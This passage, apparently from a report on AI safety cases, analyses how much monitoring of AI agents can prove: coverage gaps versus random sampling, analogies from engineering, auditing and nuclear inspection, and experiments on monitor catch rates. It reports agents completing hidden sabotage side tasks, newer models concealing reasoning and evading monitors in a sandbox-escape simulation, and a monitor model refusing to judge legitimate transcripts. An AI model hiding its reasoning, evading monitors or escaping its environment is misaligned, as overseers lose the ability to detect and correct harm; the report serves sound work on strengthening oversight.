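In the first case, the monitor reads everything except the database tool's actions, which make up 1,000 of the month's million. Coverage is 99.9%, the gap is structural, and the monitor finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the harm rate in the covered traffic could be as high as 3 in 999,000, or about 3 harmful actions a month. The other 1,000 actions could all be harmful, so the upper bound is about 1,003 per million.

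Under the second arrangement, the monitor reads a random 10% of all actions, including those in the database tool, and again finds nothing. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, or 30 per million. The monitor reads about a tenth as many actions as under the first arrangement, yet the company can make a claim more than 30 times as strong.

These figures describe the underlying rate, so they also apply to a later month if the same agent does the same work. For the month just ended, they are a little lower. Under the first arrangement, 999,000 actions have been cleared for certain and 1,000 remain in doubt. Under the second, the chance that a 10% sample misses all of $k$ harmful actions is about $0.9^k$. This falls below 5% once $k$ reaches 29, so up to 28 harmful actions remain possible at that threshold.

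The result goes against the reasonable intuition that reading a larger share of actions gives stronger evidence. *Missing data as data* suggests that we should be more confident there were no burglaries in a city where 99% of people respond to a survey and none reports a burglary than in one where only 10% respond and none does. That is right if the people who didn't respond are much like the rest, but it would be wrong if the missing 1% all lived on the one street that burglars visit. In the 10% sample of agent actions, the 900,000 unread actions were chosen at random, regardless of whether they were harmful, so if there had been hundreds of harmful actions, some would almost certainly have turned up among the 100,000 that were read. The 1,000 unread actions in the database tool were not chosen at random, so the 999,000 read actions don't provide comparable evidence about them.

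To match the random sample's bound of 30, the structural gap would have to shrink to about 27 actions, which is coverage of 99.997%.

The smaller bound for the 10% sample does not make it the safer arrangement. The 1,003 is a limit on what the company can prove, and the true number of harmful actions may be zero if the database tool does nothing important. The bound of 30 also has weak points. It holds at 95% confidence, so an unlucky sample could be misleading, and it assumes that the monitor samples single actions. Suppose instead that the million actions came from 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, and the monitor reads a random 1,000 complete runs. With no findings, about 28 runs could still contain harm. If every action in those runs were harmful, the total would be 2,800, which is more than the 1,003 for the structural gap.

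### One harmful action or many

If the company cares about a single action, a 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including it. The agent would have to repeat the action about 22 times, with each instance sampled independently, before the chance of reading at least one reached 90%.

The 99.9% monitor reads the action the first time, unless it happens in the database tool, in which case the monitor never reads it.

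The choice depends on which harm the company is worried about. A bound of 30 per million may be good enough for mistaken file deletions that staff can restore from a backup, but it gives little assurance if one action could publish the company's customer records.

Real monitors also miss some of the actions they should catch. With a catch rate of 80%, reading 100,000 actions provides about as much evidence as reading 80,000 with a perfect monitor, so the bound becomes $3/80{,}000$, or about 38 per million. The structural gap's bound hardly changes, because almost all of it comes from actions that the monitor never reads.

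| | 99.9% read, structural gap | 10% read at random |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound per million, perfect monitor | about 1,003 | about 30 |
| Upper bound per million, 80% catch rate | about 1,004 | about 38 |
| Chance of flagging one harmful action, perfect monitor | 100% outside the gap, 0% inside | 10% |
| Chance of flagging one harmful action, 80% catch rate | 80% outside the gap, 0% inside | 8% |

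At 8% per action, the agent would need about 28 repeats for a 90% chance of at least one flag. This assumes that the monitor misses actions at random. If it always misses a certain kind of action, repeats don't help, and dividing by 0.8 understates the possible harm from such actions. The 80% figure has to come from tests, and experiments on what monitors miss in the activity they read give quite varied results.

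Meletis and colleagues describe a way of stating such results that would suit a safety case. Veterinary authorities choose a "design prevalence", a level of infection they want to detect, and then calculate the chance that their testing would find at least one case at that level. The company could choose 50 harmful actions in the million. With a 10% sample and an 80% catch rate, the chance of at least one flag would be $1 - 0.92^{50}$, or 98.5%. For 10 harmful actions, it would be 57%. If all 50 were in an unmonitored database tool, the chance would be zero.

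The company can then work out how much a month without flags should change somebody's mind. A manager who initially saw a 20% chance that the agent was doing 50 harmful things a month, and an 80% chance that it was doing none, should lower the 20% to about 0.4% after a month in which the sample produced no flags. If the suspicion was instead about the unmonitored database tool, it should stay at 20%.

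### Does 99% coverage fail in the long run?

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that monitoring is inadequate for AI agents because small gaps compound. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, McCann reasons, each action has a 1% chance of falling in the gap, and over $n$ independent actions the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each action independently has a 99% chance of being monitored, the chance that at least one goes unmonitored is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. Agents routinely take hundreds or thousands of actions on one task, so McCann concludes that 99% coverage is "structurally inadequate" for them.

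The arithmetic is correct, and it supports the narrower conclusion that some action in a long task will almost certainly go unwatched. If 1% of actions are unwatched, a task of 1,000 actions will include ten of them on average. McCann's formula is a good way to show that a company would be wrong to claim it had watched everything its agent did.

The formula has two weaknesses even before harm is considered. First, McCann's 99% is a share of pathways, not necessarily of actions, and an agent might use the one unmonitored pathway constantly or never. Second, the actions are rarely independent. An agent that spends a day editing text may never use the unmonitored pathway, while one that spends the day on database work may use it from the first action. For a structural gap, the company should count the actions that went through it instead of using the exponent.

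To get from unwatched actions to harm, the calculation needs the rate of harm among them, $q$:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01q)^n$$

If one unwatched action in 10,000 is harmful, the chance of at least one unwatched harmful action in 1,000 actions is about 0.1%. McCann's figure for at least one unwatched action of any kind was 99.996%. If $q$, the harmful share of unwatched actions, is zero, the chance of an unwatched harmful action stays at zero however long the agent runs. The company can't measure $q$ with the monitor, so it is left with the worst-case bound and whatever evidence it can find to narrow it.

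But compounding does matter at scale. With the same $q$, the chance of at least one unwatched harmful action reaches 63% over a million actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes the same point about failures rather than gaps. A guarantee that no more than 0.5% of actions fail is compatible with a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions. A company that can't tolerate any failure in a quarter should calculate the rate it needs from the number of actions it expects in that quarter.

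Compounding can also help the monitor. If a harmful project requires three separate actions, and each has an independent 1% chance of going unread, the chance that all three go unread is one in a million. As before, this calculation fails if the whole project can take place inside a structural gap.

McCann proposes building agents so that every action has to pass through a single checkpoint. This would remove the structural gap by leaving no unmonitored channels, which is a good reason to prefer such designs where a company can afford to rebuild its software. Harm would still be possible, because the checkpoint enforces whatever policy the company gives it, including a bad one. McCann acknowledges this, and also accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many uses.

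### Narrowing the worst case

In the earlier example, the company read 999,000 actions in a month and left 1,000 database calls unread. The worst case is 1,000 harmful actions because the company has assumed nothing about those calls, although it usually knows something about them.

The most useful facts are often about what the channel can do. Suppose permission records show that 950 of the 1,000 calls came from an account that can only read public documentation. If reading public documentation can't be harmful, at most 50 calls could have been. This narrows the range for $q$ in the formula from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and 0.05. A reviewer should probably then read the remaining 50 calls. Limits on the channel can also cap the damage without changing the count, for example when the tool can reach only a test copy of the data.

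Another safeguard may cover some of the same activity. For example, the database administrator's evening review covers changes but not reads. If the administrator catches 90% of the harmful changes planted in drills and has found nothing this month, two real harmful changes would both have escaped the review only 1% of the time, assuming the administrator's misses are independent.

Any set of safeguards can fail together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the invented example of a caregiving robot with three safety layers that hold 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If the layers fail independently, multiplying these figures gives a 79% chance that all three hold. Without that assumption, the guaranteed minimum is 77%, which is only slightly lower. Independence matters far more when either of two safeguards would be enough. Two monitors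 that each miss 20% of harmful actions would both miss 4% if their errors were independent, but up to 20% if they made the same errors, as they might if both ran on the same language model. The robot paper suggests that joint failures are easier to estimate when one layer doesn't share the language model that the others use. The administrator is the only safeguard for the unread database calls, so the company should check that whatever stopped the monitor from reading them didn't also affect the administrator's log.

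If the company stored the 1,000 calls, it can also have someone read a random sample of 300. If none is harmful, the rule of three gives a harmful rate of at most 1%, or about 10 of the 1,000. Reading those 300 calls reduces the worst case far more than monitoring another million actions on channels the monitor already reads. Lost transcripts must still be counted at their worst case unless another system kept a copy.

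Where the company can't inspect the unread calls, it may be willing to assume that they don't differ too much from the rest. Dominitz and Manski call this a bounded-variation assumption. If the harm rate in the database tool is at most one percentage point above the rate elsewhere, which was zero this month, then at most 10 of the 1,000 calls were harmful. The one-point limit is the weak part of this argument. For polls, Dominitz and Manski discuss using the record of past errors, drawing on a study of 4,221 state-level polls from 1998 to 2014. They caution that the record helps only if conditions have stayed similar. They also suggest following up with people who didn't respond. A company could look at channels where it added monitoring late and see how much their harm rates differed from those it already knew.

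Comparing teams may also narrow the range. Suppose two teams use the same agent for the same work, and the monitor reads 70% of the first team's actions and 98% of the second's, with no findings. The first team's data alone put the upper bound on its harm rate at a little over 30%. If both teams have the same harm rate, the second team's bound of about 2% also applies to the first. Manski uses this method to combine survival rates from several doctors' patients. The method depends on the two groups being alike, and a team with less monitoring may well be doing different work.

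*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends that researchers report how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds. For the database tool, the company's safety case could do this in a few lines:

| What the company knows or assumes about the 1,000 unread calls | Most that could be harmful |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| 950 came from an account that can only read public documentation | 50 |
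| Somebody read a random 300 and found no harm | about 10, at 95% confidence |
| Their harm rate is at most one percentage point above the rate elsewhere | 10 |

The last two entries are almost equal, but one comes from reading 300 calls and the other from an unchecked assumption. A safety case that gave only the figure 10 would hide this difference.

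## How other industries record what their monitoring missed

Engineers, auditors and nuclear inspectors also must draw conclusions about things they could only partly check, and they have had decades to agree on rules for doing so. Software testers also measure coverage, and researchers have studied how much can be learned from it.

### Faults that self-tests miss

A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years before anyone needs it to close. If it jams open, nothing looks wrong until the emergency. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists emergency shutdown systems, automatic train stops and airbags as typical safety systems. Many such systems run automatic self-tests, which find only some dangerous faults.

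In IEC 61508, the main international standard for these systems, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect is the "diagnostic coverage". Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* gives the formula for the rest. If dangerous failures occur at a rate $\lambda_D$ and diagnostic coverage is $DC$, the rate of undetected ones is

$$\lambda_{DU} = \lambda_D\,(1 - DC)$$

These faults stay in place until a technician does a proof test, which is a full manual check, perhaps once a year. A fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval $T$. If the proof test finds everything, the chance that the system is broken when somebody needs it is about

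$$\lambda_{DU} \times \frac{T}{2}$$

If a system has one dangerous failure per million hours and 90% diagnostic coverage, undetected failures occur once per ten million hours. With a proof test every year (8,760 hours), the chance of finding the system broken is about 4.4 in 10,000. At 99% coverage, it is about 4.4 in 100,000. These figures ignore the short time that repairs take after a self-test finds a fault. IEC 61508 grades safety functions in levels a factor of ten apart, so on this measure, raising coverage from 90% to 99% improves the system by one level.

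Proof tests miss faults as well. The trade article *Safety* warns that engineers are rarely right to assume that the test finds every remaining fault, and adds a term for those that stay until the system is scrapped. If the proof test finds a share $C$ of them and the system lasts for a time $L$, the chance becomes

$$C\,\lambda_{DU}\,\frac{T}{2} + (1-C)\,\lambda_{DU}\,\frac{L}{2}$$

With a 15-year life and a proof test that finds 90% of the remaining faults, the results are:

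| Diagnostic coverage | Proof test finds everything | Proof test finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 in 1,000 | 10.5 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 4.4 in 10,000 | 10.5 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 4.4 in 100,000 | 10.5 in 100,000 |

Neither test finds one tenth of the faults, and these contribute more to the total than the other nine tenths because they last for years. A structural gap that no other safeguard covers has a similar effect. For the company with the coding agent, the size of the unmonitored share therefore matters less than how much of that share no other safeguard would ever catch.

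Engineers record the gap component by component. *How to calculate proof test coverage*, from exida, a firm that sells this kind of analysis, describes asking how each component's failure would affect the product, whether the self-tests would detect it and, if not, whether the proof test would. The company could make the same list for its agent's channels, with the database administrator's evening review in the last column. The list also needs checking against what staff actually do. Risknowlogy's *Proof Test or Diagnostic Test* raises the question of whether maintenance records confirm the test interval. If technicians do the yearly test every other year, the figures in the middle column double.

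Diagnostic coverage is a stricter measure than the coverage figures AI developers publish. A dangerous fault counts as undetected if the self-test either skips the faulty part or checks it and misses the fault. The measure therefore combines coverage and catch rate, so a monitor that reads 99.9% of traffic might have far lower diagnostic coverage.

### Audit opinions with an exception

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatements, meaning errors big enough to matter to readers. Sometimes the auditor can't get the evidence for reasons such as a fire destroying the records, the company hiring the auditor after the yearly stock count, or managers refusing to let the auditor watch the count. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* sets the rules for these cases. Ireland's newest version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland)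 705* (2026), keeps them for financial years that start on or after 15 December 2026.

The auditor first looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is one, the missed procedure doesn't count as a limitation. If there isn't, the auditor judges what errors the unexamined part could contain. If those errors could be material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts with an exception. If they could be both, the auditor gives no opinion, which is called a disclaimer. Possible errors are pervasive if they could spread beyond particular items, make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts.

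The outcome of an audit depends on what the unexamined part could contain, much as Bloomfield and Rushby consider the consequences of a doubt. A missing stock count might hardly matter at a law firm but prevent the auditor from giving any opinion on a supermarket's accounts. An auditor gives an adverse opinion, concluding that the accounts are wrong, only with evidence of actual errors, never just because part of the accounts couldn't be examined.

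The standard also controls the wording. The auditor has to put "Qualified Opinion" in the heading, use the phrase "except for the possible effects of", and explain the reason in a section of its own. Softer phrases such as "subject to" are not allowed, because they are not clear or forceful enough. The company's safety case could borrow this form:

> Except for the possible effects of the agent's actions through the database tool, which no monitor read, we conclude that the agent caused no serious damage between 1 June and 15 July.

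If the tool reaches every customer record, the exception is so large that the company should give no conclusion.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not approve any individual part of them in the same report, because this would contradict the disclaimer. The auditor must also normally leave out the section on key audit matters, since it could make the accounts look more credible than they are. Safety-case methods are more lenient and let a company narrow its claim to the channels it monitored. This seems reasonable, since a narrower claim can still be useful. But as with audits, confident claims about one part, such as the code editor, could distract readers from the lack of a conclusion about the agent as a whole.

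Two other auditing rules have obvious uses in AI. In extremely rare cases, an auditor must disclaim an opinion despite having enough evidence about each of several uncertainties, because of how they might interact. And if managers limit the evidence an auditor can get, the auditor must ask them to remove the limit and, if they refuse, normally tell the board. If the auditor can't get the evidence another way and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must resign where the law and the stage of the work allow it. The managers' refusal may also change the auditor's view of the risk of fraud. By the same reasoning, a channel that a developer declines to monitor deserves more suspicion than one it failed to monitor because of a system crash.

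ISA 705 has no formula for deciding whether a gap is pervasive, so two auditors could disagree about it, whereas engineers working from the same failure rates would calculate the same number.

### A broken record of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, then attach seals and install cameras that would show if anyone moved it. While these stay intact, the inspectors can rely on their last measurement. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". When someone removes a camera or breaks a seal, the IAEA reports which material or equipment it has lost continuity of knowledge about.

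This has happened repeatedly in Iran. In June 2022 Iran removed IAEA cameras, and the agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. Al Bayan's *Nobody knows the fate of Iran's enriched uranium* (2026, in Arabic) adds that the agency has no information on the state of Iran's enriched uranium.

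The IAEA's confidential report of that date also covers an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and inspectors have never visited. The agency states that it doesn't know the plant's exact location, its status under the inspection rules, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran has not shown the agency the plant's design plans.

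None of this is a finding that Iran has diverted uranium. But *UN watchdog raises 'serious proliferation concern' over Iranian nuclear facilities* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that the IAEA sees the lack of information as a serious concern in itself. Iran replies that talks on monitoring can't proceed under the threat of attack, and that it intends to resume its obligations once conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Even if that is a fair reason for the gap, it doesn't establish where the uranium is.

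When inspectors return, they can start a new record, but they can only partly reconstruct what happened while they were away. Just before the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If inspectors return and weigh exactly 440 kg, the stockpile could be untouched, or Iran could have enriched another 50 kg in a plant that nobody inspected and moved 50 kg somewhere else. To rule out hidden production, the inspectors would need to know how much Iran produced in their absence, and they would depend partly on Iran's own records. Centrifuge parts are even harder to account for, because inspectors can't count parts in a place they don't know about.

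The same is true of AI transcripts that never reached storage, as in the Hugging Face incident. If a monitor skipped transcripts that were stored, the company can still review them, provided the agent could not alter them. A gap record should therefore list unread and unrecorded activity separately, with dates for each.

### Code that tests run but do not check

Programmers test software by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. Code coverage is the share of the program that the tests run, and the tools that measure it can list every line that no test ran. High coverage can look like evidence that the tests would find most faults.

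Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, checked this on five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They randomly drew 31,000 sets of tests from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 sets of each size for each program. The sizes were 3, 10, 30 and so on, up to 3,000 for the program with the most tests. To measure how well each set found faults, they used a tool that makes thousands of small changes to a program, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many changes made a test fail.

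They scored each set of tests by the share of all the artificial faults it detected, and again by the share it detected among faults in code it ran. The second score is the closest equivalent of a monitor's catch rate. They then calculated each score's rank correlation with coverage, where 1 means that the set with higher coverage always scores higher and 0 means no relationship.

Ignoring the number of tests, the correlation between coverage and the share of all faults found was between 0.79 and 0.95. But bigger sets of tests have higher coverage and also find more faults. Among sets of the same size, coverage generally had a moderate correlation with the share of all faults found and a low correlation with the catch-rate score. For one program, a library for handling dates, a correlation of at least 0.80 fell to about zero once size was held constant. Another program kept a useful correlation,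 between 0.46 and 0.85. More demanding kinds of coverage predicted faults no better than simple ones.

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal neglected parts of a program, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests are good. They advise against using a coverage figure as a target. Their test sets rarely reached very high coverage, so they might have missed a relationship that appears only at that level.

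Holmes later co-wrote a paper criticizing the method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They point out that coverage and the number of tests rise together, so holding one fixed is bound to weaken the other's correlation with faults found. They also object that nobody writes tests by picking a random set of a fixed size. On 231 real faults, they found that choosing tests to increase coverage detected more faults than choosing the same number at random. This is a good argument for using coverage to decide what to check next, but not for treating a high coverage figure as proof that the checks work.

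Recent studies of tests written by language models support the same conclusion. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 faults in code written by language models, each exposed by fewer than a quarter of their tests. Tests chosen for maximum coverage made the program go wrong for about a third of these faults but detected the error for only 1–2%. Often the model had written the test from the faulty code and treated that code's output as correct. A monitor that reads a harmful action and judges it harmless fails in the same way, without any change in its coverage figure.

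Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) report more favorable results for coverage in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. Using over 100,000 tests from 11 language models, they found that coverage can help compare the models' tests when the original code is correct and the tests are meant to catch later mistakes. Coverage was unreliable when the code might already contain the fault the tests were supposed to find. AI monitoring is closer to this second situation, because a monitor has to recognize harm in activity that nobody has already certified as safe.

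### Where the comparison with AI fails

The factor $1 - DC$ works for hardware because a fault is no more likely to occur when the self-test can't detect it. An AI agent with harmful aims might act differently where no monitor reads its actions, and in the worst case all the harm would fall in that gap. If all hardware faults were ones the self-test missed, the system with 99% diagnostic coverage would be broken 4.4 times in 1,000 instead of 4.4 in 100,000, as if it had no self-tests. A developer that multiplies its harm rate by its unread share is assuming that its agent is no more likely to cause harm where no monitor reads its actions.

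Auditing and nuclear inspection rules allow for people who hide things, so they are a better model for monitoring an agent that might hide things too. But auditors and inspectors mostly worry that the organization controlling the records is hiding something. An AI developer could honestly report every gap in its monitoring and still not know what its agent did during those gaps.

Estimating failure rates also takes long records. At one failure per million hours, a single device would fail about once every 114 years, but 10,000 identical devices would fail about 88 times a year, enough to estimate the rate well. Carlucci and colleagues note that there has been no catastrophic loss of control over an AI system from which to estimate a rate, and that tests of what models tend to do are too immature to provide one instead. Developers also replace their models often, and a record from the old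 model may not apply to the new one. A company could collect a useful record of common and minor harms, such as mistaken file deletions, within months, but not of the rare disasters that a safety case is mainly about.

Finally, auditors have legal powers. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 gives them a right of access to a company's books at all times and makes it a crime to knowingly mislead them. Under ISA 705, an auditor who resigns over a limitation may have a duty to tell regulators or the owners. Outside reviewers of an AI developer, even those embedded in the company, generally see what the developer agrees to show them. Legal rights don't guarantee access. Iran is bound by a safeguards agreement and has still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for 17 months. But the IAEA can report that refusal to its member states, while an AI reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement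 may not be free to disclose that access was refused.

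## Experiments on what monitors miss in the activity they read

Even if the company with the coding agent closed every coverage gap and its monitor read every harmful action, the monitor could still judge some of them harmless. Researchers measure how often this happens by having AI agents misbehave and counting the runs that a monitor flags. Reported catch rates range from about 50% to over 99%, and much of the difference comes from the test conditions.

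### Side tasks hidden among ordinary ones

In early work from 2026, METR gave AI agents an ordinary task, such as looking up how many people voted in an Austrian election, along with a side task to complete without alerting the monitor. Some side tasks were harmless, like counting the fruits in a list, while others were closer to sabotage, like installing a software package with a known severe security flaw. The monitor saw the ordinary task and a transcript of the run, but not the instructions for the side task, and estimated the probability that the run should be flagged.

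A monitor can catch everything by flagging every run, so METR set each monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate, measured on runs in which the agent did only its ordinary task.

With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the agent, monitors that couldn't read its reasoning caught an average of 52% of the runs in which it completed the side task, compared with 80% for monitors that could. A monitor that reads the reasoning in a random 65% of runs, and nothing in the rest, would also catch 52% (0.65 × 0.80). Withholding the reasoning therefore lowers detection as much as leaving about a third of the runs unread, yet the company would still report 100% coverage.

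Access to reasoning mattered much less when the agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out the useful parts. The monitors also caught the model very often without the summaries, so there was less room to improve.

Most monitors described what happened in a run fairly accurately, but they often detected the side task and didn't rate it as suspicious enough to flag. GPT-4o, for example, detected an agent running a tool that searches for security weaknesses, but reasoned that this might be part of the assigned work. The strongest monitors caught nearly all of the longer and more obvious side tasks, but did worse when a side task left little trace in the agent's actions.

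METR used only six ordinary tasks and nine side tasks. It did not train the agents to hide what they were doing, and most of them acted quite openly, so a more careful agent might escape notice more often. The monitors could also have done better with better instructions. The 80% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real deployment.

The 5% false-alarm rate can also produce more flags than staff can review. Suppose the company's agent completes 10,000 runs a week, ten of them harmful. At METR's setting and an 80% catch rate, the monitor would flag eight harmful runs and about 500 harmless ones. If staff can review only 50 flags a week, the company would have to raise the threshold until the monitor flags about 0.5% of harmless runs. This would lower the catch rate, but METR's averages don't show by how much.

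### Actions, reasoning or both

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared three monitors on a broader set of tests at OpenAI. One saw only the agent's actions (its tool use, the results and its final answer). Another saw only its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. The third saw everything.

Such tests need cases where the researchers know the truth. In one test, the agent gets a programming task that is impossible to do honestly, so if its code passes the checks, it must have cheated. In another, the researchers change the agent's instructions, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the agent's answer.

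They scored each monitor by multiplying its catch rate by the share of innocent cases that it correctly left alone:

$$\text{score} = \text{catch rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike some common accuracy measures, this score doesn't change merely because one model misbehaves more often than another, which makes comparisons between models fairer.

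The monitor given only actions got middling scores. The one given only reasoning did much better, and the one given everything generally did best. This agrees with METR's result for GPT-5. But the advantage of reading the reasoning is probably smaller for some of the harms a company worries about. In many of the OpenAI tests, the monitor has to work out why a model gave an answer, which the model's actions may not show, whereas deleting a customer database is visible in the actions.

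The score is useful for research, but a safety case needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately. A monitor with a 95% catch rate and a 20% false-alarm rate scores 0.76, and so does one with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. On 10,000 harmless runs, the first would raise 2,000 false alarms and the second 500. Guan and colleagues note that false alarms were often rare in their tests, so the score mostly reflected the catch rate.

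They also found that monitors generally did better when the agent wrote more reasoning. A developer can sometimes replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. The catch rate therefore depends partly on how much the agent is set to reason. If a team tells its agent to reason less to save money, a catch rate measured before the change may be too high.

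Outsiders can check some of this work because *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test data and the code that calculates the score.

### Long transcripts

When an agent works all day, the monitor has to find one harmful action in a very long transcript. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors do this on a simulated banking task. The agent was supposed to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed each friend, and pay them. The researchers made harmful and harmless versions of each transcript that differed only in the violation, such as a payment to the wrong person. They lengthened the transcripts by adding irrelevant email and file searches. The longest exceeded 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), very roughly 37,000 English words.

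The monitor rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for suspicion. In transcripts longer than about 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated the harmless ones as more suspicious on average than the harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the two averages shrank to almost nothing in the longest transcripts. A monitor that can't tell the two kinds apart at all will catch only 5% of harmful transcripts if its threshold allows 5% false alarms.

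This failure would be easy to overlook. The monitors began flagging harmless activity, so a company would see plenty of alerts and might conclude that its monitor was working.

The researchers largely corrected the problem by having one model extract the relevant facts from the transcript and another judge only those facts. For most kinds of violation, this put the average rating of harmful transcripts more than 1.5 points above that of harmless ones, even for the longest transcripts. The weakest model still struggled with the more complex cases.

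One monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, also refused to judge transcripts that included payments resembling money laundering. It seems to have taken the request to judge them as a request to help. It refused every such transcript up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the longer ones. If the company counts a transcript as covered once the software sends it to the monitor, its coverage will include these refusals. The company should count them separately or treat them as misses when it calculates the catch rate.

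These results don't establish 30,000 tokens as a general limit, because Yang and colleagues used one task, artificial padding and seven Claude models that newer ones have since replaced. METR found no convincing relationship between a task's length and how easy it was to monitor, although some of its weaker monitors missed more in long transcripts. OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning helps is consistent with the banking result, since extra reasoning can reveal more about what the agent is doing and irrelevant email searches can't. The company should test its monitor on transcripts as long as those its agent produces.

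### When the next model arrives

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and called this good news for monitoring. Guan and colleagues had also seen no particular reason to worry about how monitorability changed with scale.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that even a monitor with access to everything did significantly worse on Astra at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces OpenAI's figures from one test of how well models control their written reasoning, in which the success rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5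 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. A safety case that relied on the reassuring March result would have been out of date by September.

OpenAI's researchers expect this to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They base this on two indirect measures, which they call imperfect. They also call monitorability "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases.

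The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from testing several developers' models before release. In May 2026, it published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a forecast based partly on 25 expert interviews, which warned that some of the most useful ways of overseeing AI could degrade. Its December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

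Ifeng's *AI learns "mental arithmetic" and can evade monitoring too?* (2026, in Chinese) gives figures for one simulation in which AISI asked models to get out of a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert. The figure was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, whose developer AISI did not name.

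Undetected escapes made up 45% of attempts, but the other 55% includes attempts that failed, so the monitor could have caught much less than 55% of successful escapes. The 45% also leaves out the runs in which Mythos refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Undetected escapes were about 16% of all runs. The researchers had asked for the escapes and used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often undetected escapes would happen in normal use.

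AISI also measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model. A model that needs to write less down leaves the monitor less to read. In an earlier estimate for Astra's release, AISI cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, so this result may be somewhat inflated.

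AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. In its simulation, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

Suppose the company measured an 80% catch rate on its old agent and keeps using that figure after upgrading the agent. If the true rate for the new agent is 52%, the monitor now misses 48% of the harm instead of 20%, even though the monitor and coverage are unchanged. A better monitor might make up the difference, since METR found that more capable monitors caught more. But monika_j and Hobbhahn point out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so one upgrade may change both the agent and the monitor. The company should repeat the test whenever either changes.

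The new test also needs new transcripts. If staff give the monitor the same 200 written examples every time, the catch rate will stay about the same even if the agent has become harder to monitor. Fixed examples can only show whether the monitor itself has got worse.

A falling catch rate can also make an agent look safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This could happen if Astra misbehaved half as often and the catch rate stayed the same, or if it misbehaved as often as Sol and the catch rate halved. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra respects restrictions better, so at least part of the improvement is probably real, but the number of flags alone can't show how much.

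### What belongs beside a catch rate

A catch rate without its conditions is therefore weak evidence. The company's safety case could include an entry like this:

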